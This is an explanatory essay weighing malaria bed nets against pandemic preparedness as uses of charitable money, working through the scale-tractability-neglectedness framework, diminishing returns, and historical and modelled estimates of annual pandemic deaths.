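# Why pandemic preparedness may be more neglected than global health, and what that means for choosing a cause

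## The choice between malaria nets and pandemic preparedness

A donor with $1 million to spend on health could buy mosquito nets for families in malarial regions, or help pay for pandemic preparedness, which is work done before an outbreak to prevent, detect or contain it. Randomised trials support the use of nets, and surveyors can check within months whether families have hung them up. There is much less evidence for preparedness, since most of its benefit comes only if a pandemic occurs, but a single bad pandemic can kill tens of millions of people. Some people who try to do the most good with limited money argue that preparedness is the better use of it, because governments and donors spend little on preparedness relative to the harm it could prevent. A health ministry dividing a larger budget faces a similar choice, as does a graduate choosing a career.

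### What a net does and who gets one

Malaria comes from a parasite that some mosquitoes pass on when they bite. It killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Malaria* (2025). About 95% of those deaths were in WHO's African region, where roughly three-quarters of the dead were children under five.

A treated net hangs over the bed, where its mesh keeps mosquitoes off the sleeper and its insecticide kills or repels those that come close. Most nets rely on pyrethroids, a family of insecticides to which mosquitoes have been developing resistance. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* lists confirmed resistance in 48 of the 53 countries that tested for it between 2020 and 2024. Manufacturers now add a second ingredient to restore the effect. The two main newer types of net made up 84% of shipments to sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, up from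 10% in 2019.

In most malarial countries, the national malaria programme gives families free nets in a mass campaign about every three years, either door to door or at a central point. Clinics and schools give out more between campaigns. The Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, buys nets for these campaigns, and other funders usually pay to deliver them, the largest being the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Even so, only 47% of people at risk in sub-Saharan Africa slept under a treated net in 2024.

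The Against Malaria Foundation tells donors in *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) that $2 buys a net, but that price covers only the net itself. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few, includes delivery. Its *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) puts the cost in Uganda at $4.25 per net, not counting the government's in-kind contributions. At that price, $1 million delivers about 235,000 nets. GiveWell assumes that families use 63% of them, that 1.8 people sleep under each net in use, and that 17% of those people are under five. On these assumptions, about 45,000 young children and 220,000 older children and adults would sleep under nets for about two years, until the nets wear out. GiveWell estimates that a net cuts a young child's risk of dying from malaria by about half. From this, after many adjustments, it calculates a cost of $3,000 to $8,000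 per death averted.

### What preparedness consists of

Pandemic preparedness has no single product to count. Different professions do different parts of the work, and a donor could fund any one part without funding the others.

Surveillance is the effort to notice an outbreak early. *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that health authorities mostly notice a new disease by its symptoms, when patients reach hospital or pupils stay at home. They would miss a pathogen that spreads for years without symptoms, as HIV can. One remedy is metagenomic sequencing, in which a laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater or a nasal swab instead of testing for known germs. This needs laboratories with trained staff and a steady supply of samples. The United Kingdom is piloting a scheme called mSCAPE that analyses data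 from diagnostic laboratories across the country for signs of new pathogens.

Vaccine work before an outbreak includes researching broad-spectrum vaccines, which would protect against many related pathogens, and maintaining factories that can switch quickly to a new product. The factories are hard to fund because someone has to keep them staffed and ready in the years when nobody needs them.

Vaccines and drugs also have to match the pathogen, whereas a mask works against anything airborne. 80,000 Hours favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks that typically filter out 99% of particles, cost less than $50 and last more than ten years in storage. A million dollars would buy at least 20,000 of them, excluding storage costs. Researchers at the non-profit Blueprint Biosecurity estimate that a stockpile for essential workers worldwide would cost around $50 billion over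 20 years.

Laboratory safety work aims to prevent outbreaks that researchers might cause. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, the virus leaked from a British laboratory and caused the last death from the disease. A flu strain that appeared in 1977 was so similar to one from 1950 that a botched vaccine trial is a plausible source. This work ranges from handling samples more safely to screening customers who order custom-made DNA.

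Some pandemic preparedness is useful even without a pandemic. Surveillance can detect small outbreaks, and better masks stop ordinary infections. But a donor who pays for a stockpile of respirators has to accept that most of them will expire unused if there is no pandemic.

### Where the comparison came from

The comparison developed within effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. GiveWell made nets a benchmark in the movement, and reports that it has directed more than $600 million to net campaigns (GiveWell, 2026). According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, developed a test around 2013 to compare whole problems as well as charities, based on a problem's importance, its tractability and how few others were working on it. He did so for GiveWell Labs, a project that grew into the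 funder Open Philanthropy. The two organisations split in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and Open Philanthropy took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. 80,000 Hours published a quantitative version of the test, which Owen Cotton-Barratt had worked out in late 2014, and gave pandemics a prominent place in its advice. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Howie Lempel discussed his years studying preparedness for Open Philanthropy. According to the episode's introduction, a pandemic on the scale of 1918 would kill 200 million people today.

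Coefficient Giving supports biosecurity and is also the largest backer of GiveWell's malaria work, so the same people have to decide how much money each problem gets.

### The terms of the comparison

A *cause area* is a broad problem, such as malaria or pandemic risk, to which a donor, worker or government might give resources. Nets are just one tool within the malaria area, and a very well-studied one. Comparing them with "preparedness" therefore means comparing a hand-picked intervention with an entire field, including its bad projects. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, records a related complaint by the writer Michael Dickens that people use a test meant for choosing between areas to choose between interventions. It would be fairer to compare nets with the best preparedness project that still needs money.

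*Marginal value* is the good that the next dollar does, while *average value* is the total good divided by the number of dollars. The two differ because sensible funders take the best opportunities first. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that malaria kills 0.88% of children under five each year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, against 0.25% in Zambia. If a million nets went to Congo and the next million to Zambia, the average net would guard against a yearly risk of about 0.57%, but the marginal one against 0.25%. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving has now committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. He accepted that more funding lowers the value of the marginal grant, but he still expects GiveWell to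 find far more good opportunities than it can pay for. The donor with $1 million needs to know what more nets will achieve on top of that funding.

The *counterfactual effect* of a gift is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. GiveWell's $276 million Congo grant will buy up to 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits it with only about 46 million extra. Without the grant, the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets. With the grant, GiveWell expects the Global Fund to spend the same amount on delivery alone.

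An *expected value* is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If each year brings a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people, the expected toll is 300,000 deaths a year, even though the actual toll in most years is zero. A donor can compare this figure with the 610,000 deaths that malaria causes every year.

One *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, with years of illness weighted by severity. A child who dies at five and would otherwise have lived to 75 loses 70 DALYs; someone who lives ten years with a condition rated at 0.2 loses two. Malaria mostly kills small children and COVID-19 mostly killed the old, so counting deaths makes pandemic work look better relative to nets than counting DALYs would, unless the next pandemic strikes the young. GiveWell's model of nets uses its own scale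 instead of DALYs. Doubling one person's consumption for a year has a value of 1, and a death from malaria has a weight of 116 for a child under five and 73 for an older person. Any such scale contains moral judgements, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the weights.

### The argument in steps

With those terms in place, the case for preparedness runs as follows.

1. Resources should go where the next unit of them does the most good.
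2. Pandemics cause very large expected harm.
3. Preparedness receives little money and attention for that harm.
4. The shortfall is systematic and will not correct itself.
5. Extra money for preparedness would reduce the harm.
6. Preparedness can therefore beat established global health work at the margin.

The opening premise is moral, and most donors do not follow it. Coefficient Giving (2025) observes in the announcement of its new name that the vast majority of giving follows the donor's own passions and experience. The argument does not address someone who gives to malaria work because her sister died of the disease, and her choice is not a miscalculation.

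Defenders of pandemic preparedness start with history to show how much harm pandemics could do. 80,000 Hours cites 50 to 100 million deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic and about seven million recorded deaths from COVID-19, though many estimates of the COVID-19 toll are far higher. It then puts more weight on pathogens that someone might engineer, for which there is no historical record. A reader can accept the historical part of the case but reject the part about engineered pathogens, and the expected harm depends heavily on whether she accepts both.

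The shortfall may persist because a country that pays for early detection also protects every other country, so each is tempted to let others pay. Coefficient Giving makes this point about scientific research, where even a large country captures only a small part of the global benefit. It adds that companies in fields like biotechnology benefit from moving fast while other people bear much of the risk. Political action has not obviously corrected for these incentives. In *Pandemic apathy*, Rendall (2024) discussed the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that repeated attempts to get a serious prevention programme through the US Congress had failed, and found this surprising so soon after COVID-19.

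But much the same explanation fits malaria. Coefficient Giving itself uses the global poor with treatable diseases as an example of people whom markets and governments fail, because they have little money to attract drug companies and no vote in rich countries. A systematic shortfall is a reason to look for good opportunities in both fields, not a reason to favour one over the other.

The evidence is thinnest on how much spending reduces harm. For nets, GiveWell relies on a meta-analysis, which pools several randomised trials, showing that distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45%. Researchers can't run such trials on pandemics. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that formal cost-effectiveness estimates for individual grants are less informative when the goal is something like reducing the chance of a bioterrorism catastrophe, and that it relies more on judgement in those cases.

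Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that pandemic preparedness can beat malaria nets. Pandemics could cause great harm, and preparedness could receive little money and do some good per dollar, but still do less good per dollar than nets. To show that preparedness does beat nets, someone has to estimate how much harm the next million dollars would prevent.

### More neglected, more cost-effective, or the right choice

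People who make this argument often slide between three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether preparedness is more neglected than malaria depends heavily on how one counts the resources already in place. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of around $130 billion for global spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks, while WHO counts $3.9 billion for malaria in 2024. On those figures, malaria is the more neglected of the two. Defenders of preparedness usually mean something narrower. Some mean that spending is low relative to the possible harm. Others mean work aimed at the very worst pandemics, which Christian Ruhl's *Global catastrophic biological risks*, a report for the donor advisers Founders Pledge, describes as disproportionately neglected. Either claim could be true even though preparedness as a whole has the larger budget.

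Neglect alone cannot establish that preparedness is more cost-effective, meaning that it does more good per dollar, because a problem may attract little money when nobody knows how to solve it. Nets, by contrast, remain cost-effective even though they attract other funders. GiveWell calls the funding of malaria programmes "fairly crowded" and reduces its estimate for Uganda by about a third for the chance that other funders would have paid, but it still values nets at roughly 15 times the same money given to poor families as cash. In *Cost effectiveness of epidemic pandemic preparedness*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant warned that the figures for preparedness were "basically made up" and added that much of the money comes from governments that would otherwise spend it on something even less useful. The reply was a guess that the figures were optimistic, and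 that GiveWell's top charities were therefore more than four times as cost-effective as the proposed preparedness measures. The two views are compatible, because preparedness can be a good use of money from a defence budget even if it does less good per dollar than nets, while money that would otherwise have bought nets has to meet a much higher standard.

Whether a particular person should choose preparedness also depends on the person. 80,000 Hours ranks pandemics among the world's most pressing problems, but it tells readers not to pick a problem on that ground alone, because their skills and motivation also affect how much they can achieve. A virologist may do far more good in a surveillance laboratory than in a net campaign, whichever cause makes better use of the average dollar. Donors don't need to match a cause to their skills, but they differ in how much they trust rough estimates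 and how much weight they give to people not yet born. A donor who wants good evidence that her money saved someone can reasonably buy nets even if she thinks preparedness has the higher expected value, though she is then no longer following the rule the argument started from.

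## How scale, tractability and neglectedness combine

Holden Karnofsky's test for comparing whole problems began as a short list of questions that GiveWell (2013) proposed asking about each cause: what the problem was, what anyone could do about it, and who else was working on it. The following year, GiveWell's staff wrote in *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas* that they could tell an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important or an unimportant one, but could say little beyond that with confidence.

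Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, asked in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) what an extra dollar of research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is. His answer was a product of three terms that closely matched GiveWell's questions, although he had not set out to formalise them. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* presents a scoring system based on the same three terms. In its current career guide, *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, the charity still recommends the test and gives pandemic prevention and global health as an example of two areas to compare.

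### The formula and its units

*Scale* is how much good it would do to solve the problem, which the formula expresses as good done per 1% of the problem solved. *Tractability*, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. *Neglectedness* is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar brings. Multiplying them gives:

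(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. Someone choosing a career can replace "extra dollar" with "extra worker".

Neglectedness in this sense depends on the percentage by which extra money increases a field's funding. An extra $1 million is a 2% increase for a field that receives $50 million a year, and a 0.02% increase for one that receives $5 billion. People also call a problem neglected when they mean that it deserves more money, which isn't true of every problem that receives little. Cotton-Barratt preferred the word "uncrowdedness" in a 2016 talk because of this ambiguity.

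*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the cancellation works whatever the relationship between money and results. The formula alone therefore gives no reason to prefer small fields. Suppose one field has ten times the budget of another, and a 1% increase there solves ten times as much. The next dollar then does equal good in both. The case for neglected problems needs a further claim about how returns change as funding grows.

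### Why the next dollar may do less

Let S be the good done by solving the whole problem, and let p(R) be the share of the problem that total resources of R would solve. The good done so far is S × p(R). The good done by the next dollar is S × p′(R), where p′(R) is the slope of p at R. If funders take the best opportunities first, this slope falls as R grows.

The usual assumption about how fast it flattens is *logarithmic returns*, under which every doubling of resources solves the same further share of the problem. In that case p(R) is k × ln(R) plus a constant, its slope is k ÷ R, and

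value of the next dollar = S × k ÷ R

Here k is the tractability, meaning that a 1% increase in resources solves about k% of the problem. If two fields have the same scale and tractability but one has ten times the budget, an extra dollar does a tenth as much good in the better-funded field.

Cotton-Barratt gave a theoretical reason to expect this pattern in fields made up of many different problems. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, all with equal benefits. Researchers who start with the cheapest problems spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten, so each batch after the first costs ten times as much as the one before for the same benefit.

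To get approximately logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt had to assume that the difficulty of problems is spread smoothly over a wide range, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. He also tried a model in which people can't tell which problems are easy, so they work on all of them at once. It had 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Raising total spending from 200 to 1,000 units cut the value of the next unit to about a quarter of what it had been, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. He expects the approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field, so it may be unreliable for the newest parts of pandemic preparedness.

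Even so, preparedness fits the model better than malaria nets do, because better masks, broad-spectrum vaccines and cheaper sequencing are separate problems of very different difficulty. Cotton-Barratt treated nets as a different case, in which something whose cost-effectiveness is roughly known is being scaled up. Nets do less good in safer places, but a net in Zambia protects a child equally well whether the world has spent $2 billion or $4 billion on malaria. Dividing malaria's burden by the malaria budget is therefore a poor way to estimate how much good the next net will do.

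Cotton-Barratt's model also suggests that tractability may matter less than scale and neglectedness. The model defines tractability as p ÷ ln(y ÷ z), where z is spending so far and p is the probability of success by the time spending reaches y. In his nuclear fusion example, annual spending is $5 billion, the annual benefit is $1,000 billion, and there is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. An extra dollar is then worth about $22. If the required spending is 10,000 times as much, a hundredfold increase in difficulty, the value only halves, to about $11.

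This works only for problems that might turn out to be easy. Few people are building perpetual motion machines, but that is no reason to fund one, since p is practically zero. The logarithm also doesn't help with a problem that is certain to take a very long time, such as sending people to other stars.

### Two diseases with equal burdens

Two hypothetical diseases, A and B, each kill 100,000 people a year, and a 10% increase in funding for either would prevent 1% of its deaths. They differ only in their budgets.

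| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual spending | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Scale: deaths averted per 1% of the problem solved | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tractability: % of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % increase in resources per extra $1 million | 0.1 | 1 |
| Deaths averted per extra $1 million | 10 | 100 |

Preventing one more death costs $100,000 in cause A and $10,000 in cause B. B remains the better choice unless it is also more than ten times harder to make progress on.

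The gap narrows as B's budget grows. Under logarithmic returns, an extra $1 million for B averts 50 deaths once its budget reaches $200 million, and 10 once it reaches $1 billion, the same as for A. Raising B's budget to $1 billion would take another $900 million a year and avert about 23,000 deaths a year. The average cost would be about $39,000 per death averted, rising from $10,000 for the first to $100,000 for the last.

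Cotton-Barratt distinguishes how much the world should spend on a problem in total from how much good extra spending would do now. Diseases A and B should get equal total budgets, but the next $900 million should all go to B, so B is the higher priority only in the second sense.

Lead poisoning looks like a real case of disease B. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, it causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year, but received only $10 million to $15 million a year from philanthropists before 2024. Malaria and tuberculosis, with similar health burdens, received about a hundred times more. There were also known ways to reduce exposure. After authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Coefficient Giving launched a lead fund that paid out $42 million in its first year and more than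 tripled philanthropic spending on the problem. If returns are logarithmic, this increase cut the value of the next dollar by more than two-thirds. The comparison with malaria and tuberculosis covers only philanthropic money, though, and could change if government budgets were included.

### When low spending is a poor guide

A problem may receive little money because nothing works. 80,000 Hours notes that almost two-thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, yet only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its causes. Many scientists think this is very hard, which helps explain why so few try. In the formula, this difficulty belongs under tractability, but a donor usually sees the low spending before she knows the reason for it. Low spending is some evidence of low tractability, because other funders may have looked at the problem and found nothing worth funding.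 The evidence is stronger when those funders know the field well and share her goals. If all of them did, they would already have moved their money until the next dollar did equal good in every field they supported, and a small budget would be no reason to give.

A donor whose values differ from society's can find opportunities that are better by her own standards. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* describes a society that spends until the next dollar is equally worthwhile everywhere by its own standards. Someone who cares ten times as much as that society about one outcome should expect spending on it to do about ten times as much good, by her standards, as spending elsewhere. A donor who cares unusually about future generations therefore has a reason to look at pandemics. But a donor who counts all lives equally has the same kind of reason to look at malaria, since she cares far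 more about children in Congo than most rich-country voters seem to. The argument covers only options that society almost takes up, because those it never seriously considers may be arbitrarily bad.

Some systems protect nobody until they are complete. Suppose two equally populous regions each need $100 million worth of laboratories to detect a new pathogen before it spreads, and anything less will miss it. The first has raised $10 million and the second $90 million. A donor with $10 million could complete the second network, but in the first region her money would achieve nothing unless others gave another $80 million. Dividing scale by resources would still make the next dollar nine times as valuable in the first region. This is a case of *increasing returns*, where later dollars do more than earlier ones. The forum essay *Against neglectedness* calls such cases "clustered value problems",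 and its examples include eliminating an infectious disease and developing a vaccine.

80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase, but expects this mostly within organisations and thinks returns usually diminish across a whole problem. Real surveillance probably lies somewhere in between. A single laboratory sequencing samples from a busy airport could catch some outbreaks on its own, but its warnings are worth much less if nobody can act on them. According to the EA Forum, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have since proposed a version of the framework that replaces neglectedness with *leverage*, meaning how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of further work. Their version also covers constant and increasing returns.

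Other problems need a fixed amount of work. Suppose a vaccine against a family of viruses will cost $1 billion to develop, and nobody benefits until it is ready. Every dollar then contributes equally, as *Against neglectedness* argues, so past spending is no reason to stay away. Future spending still matters, because it affects how much sooner an extra dollar brings the solution. Cotton-Barratt calculates this as 1/R years, where R is annual spending in the year when the solution would have arrived. An extra $1 million brings the vaccine forward by about 37 days if funders spend $10 million a year, but by less than four days if they spend $100 million. A low budget therefore favours the neglected vaccine only if it stays low. If an outbreak prompts governments to raise spending to $100 million a year before the vaccine is ready, an early donor's $1 million will also have brought it forward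 by less than four days.

An excellent programme can also lack money even when it addresses a popular problem. In the formula, tractability describes what more money would achieve across a field, but programmes within a field vary enormously. In his talk, Cotton-Barratt showed estimates for health programmes in developing countries, where the best were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. He allows an exception for anyone in a crowded field who has a much better way of making progress than is typical there.

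Malaria nets may be a better use of a donation than the prospects for malaria funding as a whole suggest. Suppose funders doubled the $3.9 billion a year that WHO counts for malaria, and the new money averted deaths at GiveWell's estimate for nets of $3,000 to $8,000 each. It would have to avert between about 490,000 and 1.3 million deaths a year, but malaria kills about 610,000 people a year. A general doubling would therefore probably do less good per dollar than the net campaigns GiveWell selects.

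Crowding also matters less where earlier donors chose badly, because a large budget there does not mean that the best opportunities have gone. *Against neglectedness* counts four charities that appear to focus on factory farming in a Wikipedia list of 76 British animal charities. Its author expects most effective altruists to consider factory farming by far the most important near-term cause among animal causes.

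### Objections to the framework

People who score the three factors by feel can easily count neglect more than once. Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, supported the framework but described how this happens. A neglected problem scores well on neglectedness, again on importance because it remains serious, and again on tractability because nobody has yet tried the most promising approaches. If $1 million averts ten times as many deaths from disease B as from disease A, an assessor might call B ten times more tractable and then multiply by ten again for neglectedness, making B look a hundred times better than A when it is only ten times better.

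Wiblin's remedy is to rate each factor while holding the others fixed, for example by asking how tractable a problem would be if nobody were working on it. One commenter found this strange because the assessor takes an overall estimate apart and puts it back together, losing information at each step. GiveWell had a similar difficulty in 2014, when its staff could not judge importance without some idea of which victories were possible, or tractability without knowing the gaps in existing work. The formula measures tractability as progress per percentage increase in resources, not per dollar, which prevents the error when people use actual numbers but does little to prevent it when they score each factor out of ten.

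A related mistake is to measure scale for one problem and resources for another, such as by dividing the expected deaths from every kind of pandemic by the budgets of the few groups that work on engineered ones. 80,000 Hours warns against mixing definitions like this. It also recognises that much useful work isn't aimed directly at the problem, as when general biomedical research helps to explain ageing. It usually leaves this indirect work out when assessing neglectedness and lowers its estimate of tractability to compensate. If a problem receives $10 million of direct work and $990 million of equally useful indirect work, doubling the direct work adds only 1% to the total. The adjustment matters for preparedness because hospitals and ordinary vaccine factories also help in a pandemic.

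*Against neglectedness* argues against treating neglectedness as a separate factor. When nobody has spent anything on a problem, any contribution is an infinite percentage increase, and the formula breaks down. Since the percentages cancel anyway, the essay argues, one might as well multiply and divide by any unrelated number. The percentages also depend on what other people have given. A gift of $100 to a charity that has already received $100,000 is a 0.1% increase, while $200 to one that has received $1 million is only a 0.02% increase.

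Division by zero causes little trouble in practice, because 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. The remark about dragons is correct as algebra, but dragons have no bearing on what a dollar achieves, whereas the existing budget does if returns diminish. A donor can learn a great deal from the budget if a 1% increase in resources solves a similar share of most problems, but this depends heavily on those shares being similar. In 80,000 Hours' scoring tables, neglectedness can vary by a factor of a million and tractability by a factor of 10,000, so tractability can easily reverse a ranking.

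The essay is more persuasive on how quickly returns diminish. Larger problems contain more work at every level of difficulty, so money exhausts the good opportunities more slowly. For example, the essay claims that building a robust system of global governance needs orders of magnitude more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. Pandemic preparedness is similarly broad, so a large budget is weaker evidence of exhausted opportunities there than it would be for a single disease. The essay adds that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, so how well a person suits a problem can matter more than the budget. 80,000 Hours accounts for this with a separate score for personal fit, worth up to a factor of 100.

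Other critics consider the framework redundant wherever someone can estimate marginal cost-effectiveness directly, because the three factors multiply to give the same figure, good done per dollar. A researcher can estimate how many deaths a programme averts per dollar without adding up the disease's total burden or the world's spending on it, and without assuming that returns diminish. 80,000 Hours largely agrees. It calls direct comparison sensible where the data exist, and recommends the framework for political advocacy, original research and fields with few well-studied interventions.

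The remaining defence of the formula is that its parts are often easier to estimate than the whole. Most people couldn't say how much good $1,000 of research on broad-spectrum vaccines does, but they can find out roughly how much funders spend on it and at least argue about what doubling that would achieve. This is a reasonable argument for using the formula on preparedness, but not on bed nets, where it would replace GiveWell's direct estimates with worse ones.

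### Where to look first

80,000 Hours scores each factor so that two extra points mean a tenfold difference, then adds the scores. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two problems differ by at least four points, a factor of 100. It treats a gap of three points (a factor of about 30) or less as closer to a tie. Some of its scores imply that working on one problem is 10,000 times more effective than working on another, but it does not believe the real differences are that large.

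Scores this rough can still help someone decide what to investigate. In 2013, GiveWell planned to spend about 20 hours on each of many causes and about three months on each of the most promising. Coefficient Giving, which grew out of that work, has investigated hundreds of causes since 2012 and still begins with a quick look at the problem, the possible remedies and who is already working on it. Over the past decade it has come to give significantly more weight to importance. It gives somewhat less to tractability, because a cause that looks intractable in its second year may become tractable by its fifth. It also funds work in crowded fields if the problem is important enough.

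The test cannot settle a choice between two problems that have both passed this first screening. 80,000 Hours would consider even a tenfold difference in good done per dollar too small to be sure of, but a difference of that size, in either direction, would decide between preparedness and nets for most donors who want to do the most good.

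## How many deaths pandemics cause in an average year

Annual deaths are fairly easy to estimate for malaria but very hard to estimate for pandemics. WHO estimates that malaria killed 578,000 people in 2015 and 610,000 in 2024, so one year's toll is a good guide to the next. Pandemics are too irregular for that, so researchers estimate an annual average instead. Their main estimates range from 720,000 to 2.5 million deaths a year.

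### Averaging something rare

The average number of pandemic deaths per year depends on how often pandemics start and how many people they kill. Researchers estimate both from records of past epidemics. The worst possible pandemic has probably not happened yet, so they also fit a curve to the recorded death tolls to estimate the probability of larger ones.

A few very large events usually account for most of the average. Here is an imaginary century with 26 outbreaks:

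| Deaths per outbreak | Outbreaks | Total deaths | Average per year | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 million | 4 | 4 million | 40,000 | 3.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 10 million | 100,000 | 8.8% |
| 100 million | 1 | 100 million | 1 million | 87.6% |
| All outbreaks | 26 | 114.2 million | 1.14 million | 100% |

If the largest outbreak had come a year after the century ended, the average would have been 142,000 deaths a year, far fewer than malaria causes. If two outbreaks of that size had fallen within the century, it would have been more than 2.1 million. The underlying danger could be the same in all three cases.

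Pandemic death tolls are *heavy-tailed*, which means that the probability of a pandemic falls only slowly as its death toll grows. Even after centuries of records, one more pandemic can multiply the average several times over. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so measuring one more person barely changes the average of a large sample.

### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled records of 476 epidemics that began after 1600. They estimated severity from the 395 that occurred through 1945, because vaccines and treatments cut many later ones short. They had a death toll and a duration for 182 of these. Historical sources showed that another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and gave no death toll for the other 105.

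They measured each epidemic by its *intensity*, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 32 million people by their figure, or 5.7 per 1,000 people per year. COVID-19's intensity was 0.33 per 1,000 per year, based on reported deaths in its first 72 weeks.

They estimate that if epidemics keep starting at the rate they did between 2000 and 2019, one as intense as the 1918 flu should occur about once every 400 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 once every 59 years. To account for how bad COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and contact tracing, they also considered a pandemic eight times as intense as the recorded one. They estimate that a pandemic of that intensity would occur once every 209 years, which gives a 38% chance of one during a 100-year life.

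The curve they fitted has a very heavy tail. For large epidemics, the probability of exceeding an intensity *i* is proportional to *i* to the power of −0.71. An epidemic at least ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely, since 10 to the power of −0.71 is roughly 0.19. Each tenfold increase in intensity therefore adds about twice as much to the average as the one before, because it brings ten times the deaths at a fifth of the probability. This continues without limit, so the curve has no finite average unless we assume a maximum number of deaths.

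The estimated annual death toll depends heavily on how intense we assume an epidemic can get. A rough calculation from the fitted curve assumes 8 billion people and 0.7 epidemics a year, most of them small and each lasting one year. (That frequency reproduces the 400-year figure for 1918.) If no epidemic can be more intense than 1918, the curve implies about 330,000 deaths a year. If the ceiling is ten times higher, it implies 700,000, and if the only limit is the world's population, about 1.65 million. Malaria's toll lies between the two lower figures. We can't tell from the records which ceiling is right, because they contain nothing close to the higher ones.

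Marani and colleagues report narrow ranges around their return times, such as 332 to 489 years for the 1918 flu. They calculated these ranges by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50%. The ranges therefore account for errors in the records, but not for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape for events worse than any on record.

A preliminary reanalysis of the same records averages actual epidemics that killed at least one in 100,000 people worldwide, instead of using the curve. Over four centuries, these epidemics came about every four years and each killed an average of 7 in 10,000 people, equivalent to 5.6 million today. The reanalysis puts the expected toll at about 1.6 million deaths a year, although these rounded figures give 1.4 million. But since 1945, such epidemics have come only about once a decade. At that rate, the same average severity gives 560,000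 deaths a year, slightly fewer than malaria causes.

### Modelled pandemics

Two other estimates rely on models for rare events that have few historical precedents. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) looked only at influenza and found six pandemics since the 1700s that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, or 2 million to 6 million people at the 2017 population. For worse pandemics they used models built for insurers, one of which put the yearly chance of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1%.

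The economists estimate that pandemics kill an average of 720,000 people a year, only 28,000 of them in high-income countries. Severe pandemics account for about 95% of these deaths, with 0.93 deaths per 10,000 people a year compared with 0.05 for moderate ones. In *The Inclusive Cost of Pandemic Influenza Risk* (2016), they found a similar pattern for economic and human losses combined, where pandemics that would kill more than 7 million people accounted for about 95% of the expected cost.

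The highest of the main estimates comes from Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a study first released by the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They simulated the coming year 100,000 times. For each outbreak, their model draws the pathogen's characteristics from probability distributions based on past outbreaks. It then simulates the disease's spread through the world's population until transmission stops, accounting for travel, medical technology, preparedness and public health measures.

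Respiratory pandemics cause an average of about 2.5 million deaths a year over the 100,000 simulated years. Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of these and new coronaviruses for 890,000. Ebola and similar viruses add only 26,000 a year, because their distinctive symptoms and need for direct contact make them less likely to spread across the world.

Most simulated years have far fewer deaths than the average. In four out of five, no new outbreak kills more than about 530 people. Outbreaks that each kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of simulated outbreaks but cause 68% of the deaths. Pandemics expected less than once every 200 years account for 1 million of the average of 2.5 million deaths a year.

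If we exclude every simulated pandemic that kills more than 50 million people, the remaining outbreaks would still kill about 800,000 people a year on average, more than malaria does. A sceptic who thinks nobody can model the very worst pandemics would therefore still have reason to expect great harm, provided the model is right about how often pandemics kill between 8 million and 50 million people.

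That frequency looks somewhat high against recent history. The model gives a 4.5% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than 8 million people, or an average of 3.6 such pandemics every 80 years. But COVID-19 appears to be the only respiratory pandemic since 1945 to have been that deadly, even after adjusting the earlier ones for population growth. This is weak evidence against the estimate, because even if the model's rate were correct and constant, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing at most one such pandemic in 80 years.

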